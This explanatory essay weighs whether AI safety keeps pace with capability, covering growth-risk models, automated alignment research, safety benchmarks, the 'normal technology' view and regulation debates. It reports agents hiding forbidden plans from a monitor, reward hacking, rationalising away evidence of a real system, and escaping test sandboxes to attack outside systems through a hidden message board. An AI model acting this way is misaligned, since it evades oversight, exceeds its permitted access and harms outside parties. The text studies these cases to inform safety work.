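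The result about speed also covers only an acceleration of all technology at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy instead improves on a fixed schedule, so that the hazard is A · (1 + t)^(−2), and technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. With k = 0.5, the total hazard is 2, which leaves a survival chance of about 14%. With k = 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. Faster progress is fatal here because safety doesn't respond to it. AI may be closer to this example than to the main model if capability doubles in months and legislation takes years.

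The effect of speed also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, or from developing it, which they call transition risk. If every new AI model carries a risk when a company trains or releases it, building the models sooner doesn't avoid that risk. For this reason, speed doesn't change the total in the economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk. When all the risk is transitional, a complete halt is always safest, but with a good policy response, faster growth can still be safer than slow growth.

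Aschenbrenner noted in an earlier version that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly. So wealth is a reason to expect more willingness to pay for safety, but not to expect that rules will be unnecessary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and in their model growth reduces risk partly because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

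### Models that do safety research

Spending more on safety achieves little if researchers don't know how to make AI systems safe. The second reason safety may improve with capability is that more capable models may help researchers learn how. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether frontier models, which already help to develop their successors, can give the same help to people working on alignment.

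*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI and adds a stock of safety knowledge. A unit of knowledge is the amount that halves all later hazard. How much a month of safety work adds to the stock depends on how capable the available models are. In the reference scenario the total hazard is log 4 (about 1.39), which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. If more knowledge halved the hazard throughout, the probability would be 50%, and a second halving would bring it to 29%. Stronger models could therefore reduce the danger considerably, but only if they speed up safety research by more than they add to the hazard.

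In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well current models do this work. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, they picked a small open-weight model with two to seven billion parameters and room for improvement.

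Five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and earlier results, proposed a way of retraining the small model, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring program, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes to train the small model on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started again.

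The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% on a test had closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests per problem with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on just one test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

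According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten problems, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did well in nearly all the audits with Petri, a program that invents scenarios and converses with a model to provoke bad behaviour. Variety in the tests was important for this, since the improvement didn't generalize when agents optimized for a single test.

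Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had published on the relevant problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a researcher's. But the humans submitted their designs without seeing any results, whereas the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. Their other experiment, which gave agents a human idea as a starting point, may be a fairer test of human judgment. Those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

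In most of the study, a strong model improves weaker ones, which is the easy direction. For safety research to keep pace with capability, today's models would need to help align their successors. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. On an index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full alignment training.

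That is impressive for so little data, but a two-point gap on the index is small. Sonnet 5 also optimized for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, whereas in the main experiments Petri was a separate check. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which a developer would normally do next.

The check on general abilities was also fairly loose, because it had too few test questions to detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten of the winning methods made the small models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Every drop fell within the statistical margin, but some of the added safety may still have made the models less useful.

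The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they re-ran attempts in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that a model more intent on a high score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

The researchers worry most that alignment may progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour and a computer could mark the result. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days, and some may be so new or rare that no test exists. The study is good evidence that strong models speed up safety work on problems that people already know how to measure. The same agents can speed up capability research too. The second reason depends on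 how these two effects compare, which the study leaves open.

### Understanding a danger and avoiding it

The third and most intuitive reason is that many failures of AI systems are misunderstandings, and a model that better understands what people want should make fewer of them. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model fits this expectation. The description is also compatible with Bengio's point about loopholes, since a model can fully understand an instruction and still look for a way around it.

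Robots offer a good test because a robot that misunderstands a situation can do physical damage. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to plan a robot's actions. In one example, the robot is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Placing the knife on the table fulfils the instruction but leaves it within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer and closing it is safe. The model has to work out for itself which actions are dangerous. A program, not another AI model, checks each plan against fixed rules.

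Zhang and colleagues measured planning ability as the share of tasks for which a model produced a workable plan. They also measured "safety intention", which is whether the model avoids the danger even if its plan wouldn't work. The overall safety rate counts plans that are both workable and safe. Among 18 open-weight models of different sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters went with these gains:

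| Measure | Gain per tenfold increase in size | Relative to planning ability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ability | 26.8 percentage points | 1 |
| Overall safety rate | 12.0 percentage points | 0.45 |
| Safety intention | 4.5 percentage points | 0.17 |

The safety rate is close to the product of the other two measures, which accounts for 99% of its variation across all 23 models. A larger model can therefore score much better on safety without being much better at noticing danger, because more of its plans work. This means the safety rate reflects a model's skill at planning as well as its caution.

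Two models from Meta's Llama family make this concrete. The first two rows below are measurements by Zhang and colleagues, and the last two follow approximately from the product:

| | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Workable plans | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| Safety intention | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| Workable and safe | about 0.2% | about 27% |
| Workable but dangerous | about 0.3% | about 25% |

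The larger model produces far more safe plans and far more dangerous ones. The smaller model rarely endangers anyone because it rarely produces a plan that a robot could carry out. The last row matters most for residual risk, and it gets worse as planning improves unless safety intention rises too. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner in the study, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, yet more than 28% of its plans were dangerous.

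Three commercial models did much better at avoiding danger than the rest, which shows that safety intention doesn't always stay flat. Their safety intention ranged from 71% to 81%, compared with 38% to 57% for the open-weight models. All three reason at length before answering, which supports the idea that understanding helps. But open-weight models that also reason stayed below 57%, as did two commercial models tested without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods and reasoning together explain the difference, although the companies don't disclose enough to confirm this. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for current ones.

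### Advice that people cannot follow

In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different kind of understanding, whether they notice circumstances that a request only hints at. They wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solutions, such as refugees without papers or workers who can't leave an employer. When a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, for instance, models recommended contacting the local authorities.

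An AI judge scored 15 models' answers from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed well with those of people who knew the regions. All 15 models scored higher for recognizing the person's situation than for giving advice the person could follow, by 24% on average. In terms of the third reason, they often understood what was needed but failed to provide it.

Safety improved less again. The table shows how scores changed from a weaker to a stronger model by the same company, with higher safety scores meaning safer advice:

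| Change of model | Advice the user can follow | Safety from physical harm | Safety from social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.75 | +0.23 |

Social harm here means punishment by the user's family, employer or community. Safety hardly changed in three of the four comparisons, but OpenAI's models improved noticeably, mainly on physical harm.

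Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that a model's safety does not follow its capability, meaning whether a user can act on its advice. Their scores for all 15 models suggest a limited link. The four weakest models average 2.0 for safety and the other eleven average 2.8, so very weak models do give more dangerous advice. Above that level, the link largely disappears. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model overall, scores 3.08 for safety, and Kimi K2.6, whose advice is much harder to follow, scores 3.06.

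The models' tone improved much faster than their safety. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 4.76 for matching its tone to the seriousness of the situation, and across the 15 models, those that perform better overall tend to have a wider gap between tone and safety. This could affect another of the four factors, how many failures get caught downstream, because people may be less likely to question warm, fluent advice. Iranmanesh and colleagues didn't test how users respond, so this is a plausible guess.

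Both studies found that models handle social dangers less well than physical ones. In the robot study, breaches of privacy and social norms made up 18% of the tasks that all seven models handled safely, compared with 40% of the tasks that all seven failed. A hot stove is dangerous everywhere, but the right way to behave at a church service or toward a police officer depends on the place. More capable models seem to be better at the skills a task requires, such as planning, reading a situation and finding the right tone. They improve much less at noticing dangers that nobody mentioned, and in some model families they do not improve at all.

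In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. The gain in effectiveness came from organizing agents into teams rather than from a better model.

### From tests to real use

All these results come from tests, and accidents are the best evidence of how far tests can mislead. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential stolen from one of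 them to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as an explanation but later changed its mind. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, recognized signs of a real system much more often. When investigators edited the record to make reality clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Better understanding did not prevent the behavior, because the model used its intelligence to explain away the warning signs.

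Newer models do better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across Anthropic's released models. This is the strongest behavioural evidence for the optimistic case, because it concerns frontier models and a dangerous kind of failure. But the decline was uneven, with Mythos 5 unusually bad, and Anthropic credits changes in training rather than greater capability. Biased reasoning fell when it added more training exercises on alignment. Developers can make models safer as they make them more capable, but doing so takes deliberate effort.

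The 30% figure is hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might take harmful actions there too after claiming it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. As models get better at recognizing tests, good behaviour in a test will also become harder to interpret.

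Anthropic says its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The runs also lasted 10 to 34 hours, far longer than a robot-planning task or a single request for advice. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear for the first time in long tasks like these.

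The mistakes could mislead safeguards too. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the surroundings as simulated based on that reasoning. But Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably block such behaviour, and that the cyber filters on a released model would have stopped the three incidents it examined in depth.

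The accidents were also rare and happened under unusual conditions. A search of about 481 million records, most of them from testing and training, found no other case as serious. In all four, the models had been told to attack something and ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Good results in ordinary tests probably carry over to ordinary work, but they are a poor guide to rare situations in which a model has a difficult goal, a lot of time and access to real systems. More capable models will get more assignments of that kind. Anthropic's newer models improved on these measures, but the company still wants alignment and security to mature faster than capability, and it supports coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of frontier development.

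## The case that slow deployment limits harm

Limits on the pace of frontier development would matter less if new abilities took decades to reach the places where they could do serious damage. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor predict roughly that in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

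Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology because they think it will probably follow the patterns of earlier general-purpose technologies, and that anyone who expects otherwise needs specific evidence. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expected the big changes "over a period of decades, not months or years".

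Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI capability will probably keep rising but deny that danger has to rise with it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they were puzzled to gain supporters after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They wrote that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should affect their support, because their argument concerns what happens between a new capability and its effects on society.

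### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often treat as one thing called AI progress. The legal examples below extend one from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that make AI more capable | A new version of a language model | Hardware, cost and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
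| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A legal research tool that uses the model | Costly errors, and working knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | One lawyer starts using the tool | Habits, and the time it takes to learn the tool's weaknesses |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Most law firms reorganize their research around it | Company structures, professional norms and law |

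A sudden advance in invention does little to speed up the stages that follow. Electric power is the main historical example for this argument. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained a lot only when they redesigned their entire plants around the production line, which also required changes in how they organized work and whom they hired.

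Deployment can be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier helped list about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the maltreatment of children. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why people are cautious. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

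Counting users can make AI seem to spread faster than it does. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study that found this estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that people are a quarter more productive while they use AI.

The guide sums up the distinction as "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, yet the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access gives people less time to adapt. Early internet users learned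 gradually as prices fell, but people now have to decide about each new ability as soon as it appears.

If this pattern holds, the number of uses will grow most slowly in hospitals and other places where a failure would be serious.

### Capability, reliability and power

A system can be capable of a task and still fail too often for anyone to rely on it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete only about 37% of 100-step jobs without a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap. They compare AlphaZero, a program that learned board games in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads and each expansion of the trials had to be safe.

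The gap hasn't closed. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance*, presents two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, though they are a more realistic test than an exam.

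Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear a loss of control expect more capable AI systems to gain more power, and more powerful systems to escape control. Many of them doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit its power by restricting it to the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and having it shut down automatically when it crosses a set limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either greatly slow the work or start approving everything without looking.

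In 2025 they wrote in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also object to picturing a superhuman AI against unaided humans, because the humans would have AI too.

### Defences downstream of the model

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password might ask a model to summarize the employee's public profiles and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Both requests are ordinary office work, and the harm comes from how he combines them, which the model can't detect. Anderljung and colleagues raised a similar difficulty as a reason to regulate frontier models, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenders should rely on email filters, browser warnings, secure operating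 systems and staff training, all of which already work against human criminals. To prevent biological attacks, they would control access to dangerous materials.

These defences don't depend on who or what is behind an attack, so they would also help against a misaligned system. They are part of a strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, which means acting in advance to reduce the harm when something goes wrong. The strategy also includes early-warning systems, mandatory reports of failures, protection for whistleblowers and public money for defensive research.

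Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that such limits can last. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to find everyone doing it. Keeping the technology from wealthy states and companies would take "unprecedented levels of international coordination". They also think the limits would do harm. If most of the economy relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose everybody, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders might also lose access to tools that determined attackers would build for themselves.

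This is their most direct challenge to the idea of a global framework, though they generally favour more international cooperation. They advise releasing open models and encouraging competition, which would spread defensive tools, but they admit this is a gamble because it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control if one proved possible. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

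The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that restrictions are futile, because most apply only in one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. An advocate of global rules could accept the first reason and argue that the rules should therefore be global. The second is harder to answer, because no treaty can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

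### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Slow diffusion may not be enough to limit harm if rivalry between countries makes them careless. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect rivalry to make countries careless about accidents. A country that lets its hospitals or railways adopt unsafe AI will mostly injure its own people, so it has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

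Narayanan and Kapoor think that, for accidents, nuclear power is a better comparison for AI than the usual one, nuclear weapons. States raced to build nuclear weapons because their rivals' weapons threatened them. There was no similar race to build nuclear power stations, and many people who lived with the risk of an accident turned against the technology. Likewise, American and Chinese politicians talk about a race to develop AI models, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw neither country rushing to adopt AI haphazardly.

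The comparison with nuclear power has limits. The paper itself excludes military AI and treats cyberattacks on other countries as misuse, to which the argument about local harm doesn't apply. Even with nuclear power, the harm wasn't always local, since fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident crossed many borders. The comparison also assumes that accidents happen where people adopt AI. But an accident during development could harm people anywhere with an internet connection, and the two countries are racing over development.

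### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true value is zero and further research could tell us. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was either going to meet the Earth or not, and better measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet and more observation is unlikely to reduce it to a yes or a no.

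"AI as Normal Technology" discusses the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to make as many as it can. The paper argues that nobody would give such a system that much power, because it would first have to prove itself at smaller jobs. A robot that broke traffic laws or stole when sent to fetch paperclips quickly would never get a bigger assignment. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, but it treats this as an engineering problem and notes that better AI also improves the detection of deception.

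A speculative risk may still be large. Before astronomers had better measurements, the asteroid could have turned out to be on course for Earth. They had years to measure it before it arrived, but with AI the first decisive evidence of danger might be an accident. Small jobs also reveal little about how a system will handle large ones unless it behaves the same way in both. That assumption is less safe than it looked in 2025, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often privately considered whether it was being tested.

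*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that having gradual effects does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. A technology can spread slowly and still behave in ways that no earlier one did. We can use past experience of how technologies spread to estimate how quickly AI may reach a hospital, but not to predict what a highly capable agent will do in a laboratory.

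### How fast AI spread in 2026

Figures from 2026 partly support the expectation that AI will spread slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At that pace, which may change, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI.

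Large companies are adopting AI agents faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, because companies can buy agents much sooner than they can reorganize to profit from them. But profit may be a poor guide to risk, because an agent with access to important systems can do damage before it earns anything.

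Inside AI companies the picture is quite different:

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

Both figures are Anthropic's own, the first from *When AI builds itself* (2026) and the second from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and people still supervised that work. But even if the true figures are much lower, adoption that might take an ordinary firm a decade took Anthropic a year or two.

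Fast adoption inside AI companies isn't so surprising on the normal-technology view. Their engineers know the tools, control their own working methods and need no regulator's permission to change them, so they face few of the usual obstacles. They also work with the most capable models, often before release and before all the safeguards are in place. Adoption figures for the whole economy are therefore a poor guide to risk inside these companies, where slow diffusion offers the least protection.

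### Harm before release

The central claim, in the guide's words, is that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents were involved, of which roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents had begun to cooperate through a hidden message board and were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI's investigation blamed extreme persistence on difficult tasks, unauthorized communication and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend).

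Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, as well as internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in software it shipped, but Dubach notes that this doesn't prove the agents couldn't make one.

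Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder largely with its own AI-based defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*. Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models in its investigation because both companies restrict cybersecurity work. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that it had to use Chinese models instead. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions can disarm defenders.

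Anthropic's cases stayed hidden longer. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed three of its four break-ins, including the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. It disclosed the fourth in September. *Your Agent Doesn't Know It Left the Test Room*, by the design firm ZURB, reports that the incidents went back to April and that Anthropic found them only when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 test runs. Nobody at the company had stepped in at the time. ZURB adds that the newest of the three models stopped by itself when it reached a real system, while the oldest kept attacking.

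One company's carelessness can't fully explain these problems, because other organizations have had similar ones. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that agents at Meta and at the Chinese company Moonshot AI also broke out of containment. Potter's *The OpenAI agents didn't go rogue. They went out of scope, together* reports that agents at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also accessed systems without authorization.

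The UK institute also compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation, where no outsider could be harmed. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, tested without OpenAI's cyber filters, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to show a trend, and a released Astra would have its filters on. But developers often run tests with the filters off, and in that setting the stronger model was more dangerous.

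### Can ordinary engineering fix it?

Many security professionals blame the companies. At the Black Hat security conference in August, specialists told Axios that agents had gone beyond test environments before, and that they were surprised AI companies couldn't see it happening in real time. The National Interest (2026) traces the OpenAI attack to human decisions, each "reviewable and preventable": people lowered the model's safety limits for the test, designed an enclosure that failed, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet.

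The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to treating such incidents as the inevitable result of more powerful AI. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, he points out that most AI systems with human or superhuman performance are predictable and controllable. Chess programs are an obvious example, but they also can't open a network connection. They have capability without power, the arrangement that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and that broke down in the OpenAI test.

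Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with the security professionals that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now say that controlling agents "is not a solved problem" and will stay possible only with enough investment. That is a considerable change from 2025, when control didn't look hard to them.

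They still defend what they call the continuity hypothesis, that trouble will become visible while it is small. The agents that broke out were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. The record so far supports the hypothesis, but the outcome may also have been partly luck, since Hugging Face was unusually exposed yet able to defend itself. Willison (2026) quotes the observation that it has an "enormous attack surface" because its business involves running other people's models and code. A hospital might be harder to break into but slower to notice an intrusion, or worse at responding.

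The two readings of the incidents are compatible. The agents got out because their enclosures were faulty, and engineers can build better ones. But the escapes led to a break-in only because the agents were good enough at hacking. A language model from 2023 in the same enclosure would probably have achieved nothing. The same human mistake therefore does more harm as models improve, and developers have to make such mistakes less often just to keep the risk from rising.

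Some repairs also require more than closing a gap in a network. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on one assessment made at the start of the test. Because a long-running agent can gain new tools and abilities as it works, he thinks each change should prompt a new decision about whether it may continue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise from unexpected interactions in complex, tightly connected systems. Better parts alone don't prevent such accidents, and an extra safeguard can add to the complexity.

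It is also uncertain whether companies will do the work. Olson writes that OpenAI noticed warning signs months before the attack and failed to act on them. That supports her view that people were to blame, but it also weakens the version of the engineering argument in which companies fix a problem once they can see it.

Risks can therefore arise in development as well as at deployment. The July attack did not require customers, a product or widespread adoption. Slow adoption can still limit the harm from everyday use, where the number of uses matters most, but it gives little protection against a model that is dangerous in its developer's own test. Rules that apply only once a company offers a model to the public, such as China's Interim Measures, have the same limitation.

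Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies organize themselves, so that somebody has the job of controlling agents and the authority to insist on it. They don't conclude that the world needs a treaty. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Anthropic has temporarily paused some training. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether the public reaction will lastingly change how companies behave, and they regard the answer as a test of their framework.

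## The case that national rules and markets can do the work

Courts, insurers and national governments can all make AI companies more careful without a treaty. People who make this case may accept that risk grows with capability and that slow adoption won't contain it, but they deny that the outcome depends on a global framework. They argue that a world regulator probably wouldn't work and could do harm if it did.

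### Why a world regulator might fail

The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he concludes that a regulator would have to watch more and more developers, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialized chips. A regulator that watched only the most powerful systems would have the same problem, because if its rules held those back, others would catch up and need watching too.

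Hanson thinks a body with that reach would effectively be a world government. So far, states have mostly let global regulators scold or nudge countries, but not force them to comply. UN talks on cyberattacks fit this pattern. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 norms of good behaviour, which are still voluntary.

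Hanson also argues that regulation works best when it responds to concrete examples of things going wrong in fields that change slowly. He thinks it works less well when legislators act on broad fears about a technology that is still changing.

Hanson's cost argument is weaker than it looks, because a falling price for answers doesn't make it cheap to build the next frontier model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts that cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts only five to ten American firms that pay it. A regulator could watch those firms, although it would gradually lose control of older capabilities. The July attack on Hugging Face also gave legislators a concrete example to work from. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable remedy, so his conclusion depends on how large the risk is.

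The US government objects on principle to global regulation of AI. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator". He argued that Americans' elected representatives will regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He pointed to US work with developers on testing and to clearinghouses that coordinate the repair of software flaws. He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures (News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). In February he had made a more practical argument, that bureaucratic oversight and central control would spoil the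 benefits of adopting AI (Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*).

The administration does see some use in working with other countries. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said coordinating with allies on certain national security threats could have benefits. China isn't opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

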